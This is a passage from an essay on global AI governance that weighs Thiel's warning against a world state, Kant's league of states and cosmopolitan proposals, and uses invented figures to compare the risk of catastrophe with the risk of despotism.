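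The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended a much deeper kind of secrecy. He was a utilitarian, who judged actions by the happiness they produce, and he argued in 1874 that an action that would be wrong if done openly can be right if done secretly. He added that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret, a position that Luban, quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls "conspiratorial utilitarianism". An authority that followed Sidgwick would hide its rules about secrecy as well as its secrets, so citizens could not object to the rules, however badly officials applied them.

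Publishing the rules would not solve every problem, because some rules about dangerous knowledge are hard to state. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Physicists at least know which subject is sensitive. A similar rule for mathematics would be harder to state, because a mathematician may not know that a theorem will break a code until she has proved it.

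If a world authority specified exactly which mathematics it forbade, it would tell attackers where to look. But if it forbade anything that "weakens encryption", its officials could decide what to allow in much of number theory. It could publish each decision about cryptography once people had replaced the broken method, so that they could judge whether officials had acted honestly. A pathogen recipe might never be safe to publish, so people outside the authority would have to read the secret files on everyone else's behalf.

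## The world-state warning as a case against all global AI rules

Some opponents of AI regulation fear a world authority more than any disaster it might prevent. The best known is Peter Thiel, an American investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir. He argues that people frightened of AI and other technologies will hand power to a world government and never get it back. Thiel usually makes this argument in terms of biblical prophecy, but it does not need religious premises.

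### Thiel's argument without the religion

Thiel explained his view at length in an October 2024 interview, the Hoover Institution's *Part II Apocalypse Now*. It has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI could destroy civilisation, and people know it.
2. People who are frightened enough will accept any power that seems able to protect them.
3. Only a world government with very effective police seems able to do so.
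4. Such a government would end freedom, because nothing outside it could check it and nobody could leave.
5. It would also end progress, because it would have to stop research.
6. Fear of catastrophe will therefore bring a world tyranny, unless people learn to fear the tyranny too.

Thiel accepts that the technologies are dangerous but thinks stopping their development would be even more dangerous. Without economic growth, people can get richer only at each other's expense, and he expects the resulting conflicts to favour autocrats.

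Thiel reached the second premise through two works of fiction, Vladimir Solovyov's tale of the Antichrist (1900) and Robert Hugh Benson's *Lord of the World* (1907). In both, a charismatic politician comes to rule the world, but neither writer gives a convincing reason why everyone submits. Thiel's explanation is that people submit out of fear. He thinks neither writer could have used it because no weapon could yet destroy humanity. By 1946, an American film described the choice as "one world or none".

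Thiel's third premise relies on Bostrom's essay *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom asks what would happen if someone discovered a technology so destructive and so easy to use that civilisation would fall by default. He concludes that survival might require global governance and police able to watch almost everyone. Bostrom's conclusion is conditional, but in Thiel's view fear of AI is already pushing politics in that direction. To stop people from programming dangerous AI, Thiel says, a government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".

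The history of nuclear weapons counts against the second premise. Fear of the bomb led to the Baruch Plan of 1946, but the plan failed, and governments both armed themselves and signed treaties. Fear has been more effective at expanding existing government powers, as it did after the attacks of September 2001. Such expansion is dangerous, but much less so than a world government.

The fifth premise depends on how much AI matters. Thiel has long argued that progress outside computing has slowed badly, so he sees halting AI as close to halting progress. But he has also compared AI's importance to that of the internet in the late 1990s. If that comparison is right, limits on the most powerful models would do little harm. If AI is much more important than that, limits would do more harm, but an accident might too.

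Thiel adds that people should worry more about tyranny than about catastrophe because so few worry about tyranny now. That neglect is a good reason to study the risk of tyranny, but it does not make tyranny more likely than catastrophe. The risk is also less neglected than it was in 2024, since the US government now opposes global control of AI.

### The Antichrist and the Catholic critics

In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who will appear before the end of the world and claim Christ's place. Thiel thinks the Antichrist could be a person or a political system, and would win power by promising "peace and safety", a phrase from one of Saint Paul's letters. He gave four private lectures on this in San Francisco in 2025. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that he called Bostrom, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky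 and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist". He also named tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as features of an "Antichrist-like system" of international governance.

Thiel lectured on the subject again in Rome in March 2026. In July he and Sam Wolfe published *The Pope and the Antichrist* in First Things. The essay hardly mentions AI. It argues that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times but rarely said so openly, and suggests he suspected that the theologian Hans Küng, who wanted an ethic shared by all religions, was the Antichrist. It also quotes Kant, by way of Benedict, on an Antichrist who would begin a short reign if Christianity stopped being worthy of love. In the original, *The End of All Things* (1794), Kant says this could happen if Christianity relied on commands instead of its gentle spirit (8:339), so his worry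 was religious coercion, not peace treaties.

Catholic critics had already responded in March, when Thiel went to Rome. Bove (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* that the Italian bishops' newspaper *Avvenire* complained that Thiel's description of the Antichrist fits anyone who puts limits on progress. The Jesuit priest Spadaro (2026) is more sympathetic in *Peter Thiel in Rome*. He grants that peace can hide injustice and that technology could become a means of total control, but he thinks Thiel turns these fears into distrust of every shared institution. He also thinks Thiel's remedies, faster technology and competition between powers, make a technological tyranny more likely.

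Thiel also hopes for a *katechon*, or restrainer, the power that holds back the Antichrist in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians. In *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, the Austrian theologian Palaver (2025) replies that the idea of a political restrainer is older than Christianity and that Christians do not need one.

The religious form of the warning is harder to debate than the secular one. Lichtenberg (2026) objects in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* that if regulators serve the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed.

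First Things' *The Pope and President Tangle* notes that three popes, John XXIII, Benedict XVI and Francis, called for what Thiel fears, a public authority for the whole world. Benedict is therefore an awkward ally for Thiel and Wolfe. The same article objects that the most sustained attempt at such an order failed, since it did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. This is almost the opposite of Thiel's complaint. An order too weak to protect Ukraine is not close to ruling the world, although international rules that are useless against a strong state can still burden the people who obey them.

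### What the US government opposes

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He preferred cooperation between sovereign nations. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI system to verify compliance. So the United States opposed an international authority over AI while proposing worldwide checks on biological weapons.

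Trump's position in November 2026 was similar. According to Reuters, he said early that month that he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "bad elements" that needed careful management.

Reports differ on what he said next. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Bloomberg gives the phrase as "robust regulation". Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) also uses "robust" in its headline. The difference matters because someone who opposes only "globalist" rules could still accept strict national ones. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*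 (2026) reports that China's president, Xi Jinping, was calling for cooperation on safety at the same time.

These statements do not depend on Thiel's theory. Hürriyet Daily News explains that Trump fears international rules could hold the United States back in its race with China. That objection would be much weaker if China accepted the same limits and let inspectors check them, but Thiel's would not.

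The United States itself also makes rules for other countries. According to Business Standard, it had moved days earlier to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips. On Kant's view, such a rule is a problem because one state writes it and judges its own case.

### Where Kant parts from Thiel

Kant and Thiel both think a world state is dangerous, partly because they fear a ruler with no rivals and think such a ruler would drain people of energy. But Kant still wants states to have common rules. He condemns their attachment to "lawless freedom", which he compares to choosing constant fighting over laws of one's own making (8:354), and he makes peace an immediate duty.

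The danger of a world state is a reason to reject all binding global rules only if every such rule creates a world state or leads to one. Thiel's third premise, that only a world government could control dangerous technology, makes this seem plausible, because any serious attempt at control would then have to become a world government. Kant rejects that premise because he thinks states can bind themselves by treaty and settle disputes in a congress without putting a single power over everyone.

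Kant also proposed limits on particular activities. The third preliminary article of *Toward Perpetual Peace* calls for standing armies to gradually disappear, because they constantly threaten other states and drive them to arm without limit (8:345). The sixth forbids states at war from using assassins and poisoners (8:346). An agreement to cap the training of AI models would resemble the article on armies, although Kant doesn't mention inspectors to verify compliance.

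The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, shows that global rules can work without a global police force or army. Every member of the UN has joined it, and they have phased out nearly all the chemicals it covers. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits for everyone, though members have so far decided by consensus. AI would be harder to control, since only a few companies made most of those chemicals and they could sell substitutes.

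Thiel is sometimes closer to Kant than his reputation suggests. In the 2024 interview he said that "one world or none" has only one acceptable answer, while "Antichrist or Armageddon" makes people look for a third option. He also said that countries should perhaps have trade treaties, as long as people who do not believe in free trade negotiate them. By the same reasoning, people who fear a world state should help negotiate an AI treaty, because they would look hardest for ways it could go wrong. Thiel moves away from Kant when he treats existing tax treaties as parts of the world state, because that view makes almost any shared rule suspect.

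### Is a league the first step to a state?

Opponents of global rules can admit that a league is not a state and still argue that it will turn into one. Kant partly supports this argument, because he wanted states to keep moving towards a world republic. He meant a republic that free peoples would join by choice, but that will do little to reassure someone who fears any world state.

Some leagues have become states. The American states formed a loose confederation in 1781 and replaced it with a federal government eight years later. The Swiss cantons did much the same in 1848, after a short civil war.

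The European Coal and Steel Community is a closer precedent for an AI treaty. From 1952 it put two industries that countries needed for war under common control. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, had announced it as a first step towards a European federation. It grew into the European Union, which makes laws for 27 countries. But seventy years later the Union still has no army, and Britain was able to leave in 2020.

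The American states and the Swiss cantons were also neighbours with foreign powers to fear, but a league of the whole world would have no foreign enemy. *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (Cesarale and Pasquinelli, 2026) quotes an earlier essay by Thiel, partly about the German jurist Carl Schmitt, that rules out a world state "absent an invasion by aliens from outer space". Nuclear weapons made governments afraid of one another. An AI system that had escaped human control might instead give them a common threat, as an alien invasion would, and they might then unite more readily than they did in 1946.

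So far the record is mostly against the opponents' prediction, since organisations founded for a specific task have usually kept to that task. The prediction would be convincing if bodies that began by arbitrating or inspecting had regularly gained armed force, or if their members had regularly lost the ability to leave. For AI, the best evidence would come from an emergency. The opponents would have a strong case if governments responded to a serious accident by giving inspectors the power to shut down any country's computers, and could not take that power back once the danger had passed.

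### A treaty about one activity

Safety advocates answer that a treaty limiting one activity is not a government. Under a cap on training the most powerful models, each country would keep its own taxes, schools, courts and elections, and most companies would never face an inspection. The keystroke monitoring Thiel describes fits Bostrom's scenario, in which almost anyone could build the dangerous technology at home. As long as dangerous AI requires thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can monitor large data centres and ignore everyone else's computers.

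But this may not last. If better training methods forced inspectors to watch ordinary computers too, the treaty would still limit only one activity, but officials would need something close to the surveillance Thiel describes.

Thiel's argument is strongest against the people who fear AI most. An advocate of a cap who takes his warning seriously could set a limit on monitoring in advance and keep to it, even if some dangerous models then escaped the cap. That is reasonable for someone who expects such models to cause serious but limited harm, but someone who thinks a single one could kill everyone can hardly accept any such limit.

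### Who gains from each position

Thiel's critics often point to his business interests. The theologian Christensen, in *Antichrist or Armageddon*, observes that Thiel warns against authoritarian systems while profiting from surveillance tools that could support them. Spadaro adds that a world of competing powers is an ideal market for companies that sell intelligence systems.

Other people in the dispute also gain from their conclusions. The United States leads in AI, so a cap would hold it back more than most countries, and China would benefit from rules that slowed the United States. *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* (Faggioli, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Thiel accused Pope Leo XIV of indirectly working for the Chinese Communists by calling for AI regulation. Large AI companies may welcome licences that smaller rivals cannot afford. Safety researchers raise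 money from people who fear AI, and some might work for the inspectorate they recommend.

None of this shows who is right. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Interests matter most when a claim is hard to check, such as a government's estimate of how far a treaty would set it back, or a laboratory's estimate of how dangerous its rivals' models are.

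Thiel told his San Francisco audience that America is the natural candidate both to become the world state and to resist it. This claim does not suit his interests, because Palantir, which he founded with Lonsdale, sells to the US government. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale considers it one of Thiel's deepest points. If they are right, rejecting every international agreement on AI would not be enough to prevent a world state, because the country they rely on to resist it could become one.

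## World authority or plural order: how cosmopolitans choose

Someone can reject Thiel's argument and still not want a world state. Most of the philosophers known as cosmopolitans take this position.

### Equal concern without a world government

Moral cosmopolitanism is the view that every person counts equally, wherever they live. Institutional cosmopolitanism adds that world political institutions should embody this equality, and its most ambitious version calls for a world state. Dufek (2013), in *Why strong moral cosmopolitanism requires a world-state*, quotes several leading cosmopolitans who accept the moral view but reject the world state. Charles Beitz sees "no necessary link" between the two. Brian Barry argues that someone could count everyone's interests equally and still conclude that separate states, with only weak international bodies above them, serve those interests best.

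Dufek replies that this works only if equal concern requires little. Weak moral cosmopolitanism requires people not to harm or exploit foreigners, which separate states could manage. The strong form requires a full set of human rights for everyone, or a fair distribution of the world's wealth. He thinks only a global body with coercive power could deliver either, because rich countries would otherwise pay only when they chose to.

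For AI, the institutions needed depend largely on which form of cosmopolitanism people have in mind. Inspection and arbitration might be enough to keep foreigners safe from dangerous systems, but for everyone to share equally in the wealth that AI creates, some body has to tax the countries where the data centres are. Dufek's argument is convincing about the tax, but it shows only that strong equality needs a coercive authority, which might still spend the money on itself.

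Franceschet (2001), in *Sovereignty and freedom*, finds that liberals share the goal of individual freedom but are similarly divided over whether sovereign states protect it or stand in its way. Both sides cite Kant, and Franceschet thinks Kant's view of sovereignty is ambiguous enough to support either.

### Three arguments for a world authority

Cabrera (2017), in *Global Government Revisited*, argues that the division into states prevents people from having equal rights. Each state is responsible for its own citizens, however little it can afford. Governments also favour their own citizens over foreigners and presume that their own actions are just. Cabrera calls these faults the domestic, fiduciary and own-case biases, according to Bummel (2017) in *Contribution to GTI Roundtable Global Government Revisited*. The last is Kant's complaint that states judge their own cases. Cabrera thinks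 the remedy is deeper regional and global integration, leading eventually to a democratic world government.

The political theorist Cocks objects that Cabrera too easily assumes a world government would act ethically. Its voters could have the same biases that states have now. India and China have more than a third of the world's people, and a coalition built around them could outvote everyone else on where to put the most dangerous laboratories. Cabrera (2017), in *Author's Response to GTI Roundtable Global Government Revisited*, describes his case for world government as instrumental, so it depends on results. If a world government protected rights worse than separate states do, his argument would count against it.

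Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, predicts that a world state will form. He argues that people and groups want others to recognise them as equals, and fight when others refuse. As weapons become more destructive, this fighting does more damage, so states move from open hostility towards rules, then towards defending one another, and finally towards a common authority over violence. Wendt guesses that this will take one or two hundred years. States could keep their armies under his world state, as long as none had the right to use them unilaterally.

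Wendt thinks a voluntary league cannot be the last stage. A member could leave and rearm, and weak members would be safe only as long as strong ones chose to respect them. The great powers have the least reason to give up their independence, but he expects them to do so once smaller states and armed groups can threaten them.

He also answers Kant's fear of despotism. He argues that a despotic world state would not last, because the people it treated as inferiors would keep fighting for recognition. He thinks separate states are already despotic towards foreigners, since nobody could hold the United States to account for the civilians it killed in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

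Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, replies that very little except death lies beyond human choice. Even if Wendt is right about where history is heading, it does not follow that people should help it along. Wendt's answer to Kant is also weaker than it was in 2003. It assumes that oppressed people can eventually bring down a government, but they might not be able to if obedient AI systems ran its army and police. And if dangerous AI arrives within a decade or two, a world state that takes a century to form will come too late.

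Bostrom's "vulnerable world" argument, on which Thiel's warning relies, concerns that kind of deadline. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, and calls a technology that would destroy civilisation by default a black ball. If anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and batteries, and only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, police would have to stop nearly all of about 8,000 people. Another black ball might tempt governments instead, for example by making it safe to strike first. Only an authority that could reliably restrain states would help in that case, because domestic policing would not stop governments.

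Bostrom's argument is for a strong but narrow authority. It would need to prevent the worst disasters but would not have to make states cooperate on anything else. He admits that a world government could become a single point of failure, with no rival system from which people could learn a better way, and he leaves open whether the benefits outweigh that danger.

Bostrom also concedes that, as far as his argument goes, one dominant superpower that could impose safety on everyone would do as well as an institution that states had agreed to. This matters to a Kantian because the argument then supports universal monarchy as much as a world republic. Anyone who prefers the republic needs a further reason, such as consent.

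### Authority at several levels

Thomas Pogge rejects both the present system and a world state. In *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty*, Pogge (1992) proposes dividing government among many levels: neighbourhood, town, province, state, region and world. No level would be supreme, and people would divide their loyalty among them. In *Europa y una federación global*, Pogge (1997) adds that Kant missed this option because he thought sovereignty was indivisible, and that the European Union is an early example of such an arrangement.

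Habermas, who had criticised Kant's league as too weak, later proposed a global order with three levels, which Ulaş (2016) describes in *Doing things by halves*. A reformed United Nations would be limited to keeping the peace and promoting human rights. Large powers such as the United States, China and the European Union would negotiate about trade, finance and the environment in permanent conferences. Existing states would make up the third level. Habermas calls this a global domestic politics without a world government.

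AI would not fit neatly into either of his upper levels. Many models could both help someone start a war, which would be a matter for the United Nations, and put millions of people out of work, which would be a matter for the conferences.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö thinks all such divisions of authority have this problem, because some body must decide which level handles a disputed question and be able to enforce its decision. A global body that made the final decision would be sovereign, but if each state decided for itself, states would be back in the state of nature.

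Federal countries show that people can divide authority for a long time without settling every such question in advance. They also show what happens when a dispute becomes serious. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent paratroopers to escort the students inside. Arkansas had its own laws and soldiers, but the federal government could overrule it because it could take control of those soldiers.

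Ulaş argues that proposals like Pogge's and Habermas's are either world states under another name or less workable than a world state. He suspects that philosophers avoid the name because people today dislike it. But all these plans assume future people who care about everyone on earth, and such people might not mind a world state. This is a good criticism of an ideal for the distant future, but a weaker one of an AI authority that has to start work soon, because it would govern the people who dislike world government now.

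According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American political scientist Daniel Deudney considers a top-down world state impractical. He proposes a "negarchic" order, in which states restrain one another instead of living in anarchy or under a ruler. One of his historical models is the United States before the Civil War, when the states kept their own militias and the federal army was small. For AI, such an order might mean placing American monitors in Chinese data centres and Chinese monitors in American ones, with each side able to halt the other's largest training runs.

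The Civil War is also the obvious objection to relying on mutual restraint, which failed once the two sides cared more about slavery than about the union. Mutual restraint also needs parties of roughly equal strength. If one party gained a decisive advantage in AI, it could expel the monitors and the others could not stop it.

### Keeping many states

John Rawls, who proposes a society of peoples that includes some non-liberal ones, follows Kant in rejecting a world government. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he predicts that it would be either "a global despotism" or a fragile empire in which regions kept fighting for their freedom. He would still let a body like the United Nations condemn governments that violate human rights and, in grave cases, impose sanctions on them or intervene by force. Rawls takes his prediction from Kant and adds little evidence.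 Ulaş complains that other theorists do much the same, and quotes David Held, who dismisses the world state "for many of the reasons Kant gave". AI makes the fragile empire less likely, so Rawls's objection now depends mostly on the prediction of despotism.

Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, gives two reasons against a global state. He argues that some cultures and most orthodox religions need a degree of separation to survive, and he doubts that a global state would allow it. He also thinks that people pursue their different values best when many agents can try, and he calls the dream of a single agent, whether an enlightened despot or a global state, a delusion.

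The appeal to culture is the weaker of the two. Separate states have suppressed many minority languages and religions, and a few AI systems that everyone uses could make cultures more alike without any world government. Nancy Kokaz even argues that local communities may need a global republic to protect them from global markets. Walzer's point about many agents is better, because if thirty countries regulate AI in thirty ways, they can all copy whichever works best. But people can learn this way only from mistakes they survive, which rules out any that end civilisation.

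Kant's league preserves separate states and gives them a place to settle disputes. Klein, in *Kant e a Livre Federação das Nações*, explains Kant's choice of a league by the rule in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:224) that when two grounds of obligation conflict, the stronger prevails. States have a rational ground for building a world republic, but a stronger one for avoiding a despotic world state. They must therefore found a free league first, and the duty to move toward a world republic returns as the league prepares the way for it. The main objection is one Wendt raises against any voluntary arrangement. A league can advise a member to stop training a dangerous model, but if the member refuses, the others have only persuasion and their right of self-defence.

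### Two kinds of master

Modern republican theorists define freedom as non-domination. A person is dominated if someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power goes unused. Their usual example is an enslaved person with a kind master. On this view, a world state and a powerful neighbour are dangerous for the same reason, even if both have behaved well so far.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how these theorists disagree about the remedy. Philip Pettit thinks a world state is not feasible, and instead wants international forums in which states must give reasons that others can accept, and blocs of weaker states that can stand up to strong ones. He worries less about international agencies than about powerful states. Cécile Laborde replies that powerful states also dominate through agencies, by writing unfair rules into institutions for trade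 and finance. An AI treaty in which two countries set the limits for everyone else would be a clear example of such domination.

James Bohman adds that democracies dominate outsiders, who have no vote on policies that affect them, and he wants democratic institutions that cross borders. Catherine Lu suggests that only a world state might give every state the support it needs to govern itself effectively.

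Pettit's blocs would help most while no country is far ahead in AI. Twenty countries that together buy a large share of an AI company's services, or make parts it needs, can bargain with the company's home government. They would have no such leverage over a country that no longer needed their trade. Non-domination therefore gives weaker countries a reason to seek binding limits on the leaders early, and to insist on a vote in whatever body enforces them.

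### Weighing catastrophe against despotism

A consequentialist, who judges choices by their results, can compare the two dangers directly. The expected loss from a danger is its probability multiplied by how bad it would be. Other things being equal, a world authority has the lower expected loss if

(fall in catastrophe risk) × (loss from catastrophe) > (rise in despotism risk) × (loss from despotism).

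Suppose, using invented figures, that a world authority would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 4 percent but raise the risk of despotism from 3 percent to 8 percent. Catastrophe becomes 6 points less likely and despotism 5 points more likely, so the authority is the better choice only if despotism is less than 1.2 times as bad as catastrophe (6/5). If the risk of despotism rose to 15 percent instead, an increase of 12 points, the authority would be the better choice only if despotism were less than half as bad as catastrophe (6/12).

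How bad each outcome is depends largely on whether people can recover from it. Suppose humanity would otherwise have 10,000 good years. Extinction loses all of them. If a year under despotism loses 80 percent of a good year's value, a despotism of 200 years loses the equivalent of 160 good years, and a permanent one loses 8,000. The table compares four cases. In the fourth, the catastrophe only halves the value of life for a century, which loses the equivalent of 50 good years.

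| Despotism | Catastrophe | Loss from despotism ÷ loss from catastrophe | Authority wins if despotism risk rises to 8%? | To 15%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts 200 years | Extinction | 0.016 | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent | Extinction | 0.8 | Yes | No |
| Permanent, with lives worse than no life (150% loss) | Extinction | 1.5 | No | No |
| Permanent | Recovery after a century | 160 | No | No |

People who expect AI to kill everyone and think tyrannies always fall are in the first row and should favour the authority. People who expect serious accidents but fear that AI could make a tyranny permanent are in the last row and should oppose it. The two groups may agree entirely about how likely each outcome is.

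They may also disagree about what happens without an authority. In the example, the risk of despotism in a world of separate states is 3 percent. But if one country or company is likely to outgrow the rest, that risk might be 10 percent, and an authority that lowered it to 8 percent would reduce both dangers. Scher and colleagues hold roughly this view of their own treaty.

Safeguards also change the result. If members could reliably dissolve an authority that began to go wrong, it might raise the risk of despotism only from 3 percent to 4. The authority would then be the better choice unless despotism was at least six times as bad as catastrophe. But the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr warned that without a real sense of community among the world's peoples, a world government would have to rule by authoritarian means, so the 15 percent figure might be right for an authority founded in a hurry.

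The formula also leaves out the harm that creating a world authority could do. Rousseau thought that only a revolution could create a federation of Europe, and that the revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages. A war to force China or the United States into an AI authority could itself be the catastrophe that the authority was meant to prevent.

The decision to create a world authority may also be hard to undo. People under a world state may be unable to leave it, which is a reason to wait, since states that keep their independence can still create an authority later. Bostrom answers that a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning, while negotiating and building an effective institution takes years. States could build the monitoring system now and agree not to use it fully until they had to, but he concedes that a tyrant could also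 switch it on.

### Can rights go into the sum?

A Kantian objects to the whole calculation because a planner may not trade away consent and rights in one place to gain something more valuable in another. A small republic forced into the authority would lose its self-government, and making other people safer would not restore it. The calculation also ranks a rightful authority and a conqueror equally if they reduce the risks by the same amount.

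Consequentialists reply that if humanity dies out, no one is left whose rights could be protected. Kant sometimes sounds as if this would not persuade him, as when he writes in the *Doctrine of Right* that if justice perishes, human life on earth no longer has any value (6:332). But he was arguing there against sparing a condemned criminal who agreed to undergo dangerous medical experiments, not about human extinction. When he ranked separate states above universal monarchy, he was comparing despotism with recurring war, which humanity had always survived. He does mention a war of extermination, and he concludes that states must never fight one.

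The reply succeeds in part. Right, in Kant's sense, concerns how living people treat each other, so anyone who cares about it has a strong reason to prevent extinction. But the reply does not settle who may rule, and it oversimplifies the choice. In the invented example, humanity has a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe without an authority and a 96 percent chance with one. Someone who cites the death of humanity to justify compulsion is asking people to give up their self-government for a gain of 6 percentage points. A rule that allowed this would also allow much else, since a government can nearly always name some danger that more power would reduce by a few points.

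Kantians can more easily justify intervention when a particular project threatens everyone, because the right of self-defence already lets other states stop it. That right covers an emergency that states can see coming, but not the easily made bomb that Bostrom imagines, where the threat comes from thousands of unknown people whom only constant policing would find.

### The options side by side

| Order | Consent | Separation of powers | Exit | Correction of error | Power to stop a dangerous project |
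|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World republic | Members can give it at the founding; later generations are born into it | Possible, as in any republic | None, or only with the centre's permission | Elections and courts, but no outside example to learn from | Strong |
| Authority spread over levels | Members can give it for each transfer of power | Between levels as well as branches | Depends on who has the last word | Levels can criticise one another, and regions can experiment | Strong only if the global level can enforce its decisions |
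| Mutual restraint | Each state agrees to its own limits | States check each other, with no common legislature | Possible, but it frees the other side too | Slow, because both sides must renegotiate | Strong between equals, weak against a clear leader |
| League | Members renew it by staying | Arbitrators have no force | At any time | Members can copy success, publish failures or leave | Weak, apart from self-defence |

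A world republic is clearly better only in the last column, while a league is better on consent and exit. But the importance of each column depends on the danger, so simply counting them would be a mistake. If an AI system gives bad medical advice or puts clerks out of work, countries can see the harm and change their rules, so the ability to correct errors matters more than the power to prevent them. If a system could kill everyone, the last column matters most, because nobody would be left to correct the error.

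Cosmopolitans can also choose different orders for different purposes. Bostrom himself suggests starting with the fields where a black ball seems most likely, such as biotechnology. States could accept a binding limit on the few most dangerous kinds of AI project, with a court open to all of them, and keep control of everything else. Tännsjö would ask who decides which projects to limit. If the member states decide by a vote that any of them can refuse to be bound by, a reckless government can exempt its own project. If the authority decides, its officials can extend the limit to whatever they want to control.

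The philosopher Kai Nielsen raises a further difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a paradox. By the time the most powerful governments are willing to support a just world authority, they will also be willing to cooperate without one. Wendt's argument suggests a reply, since a later government may not be willing to cooperate, and an unenforceable promise will not bind it. For AI, the difficulty is less severe than Nielsen's point implies. Two governments may both want to stop a dangerous race but continue it because neither can see what the other is doing. Inspectors could solve that problem without the power to coerce either government.
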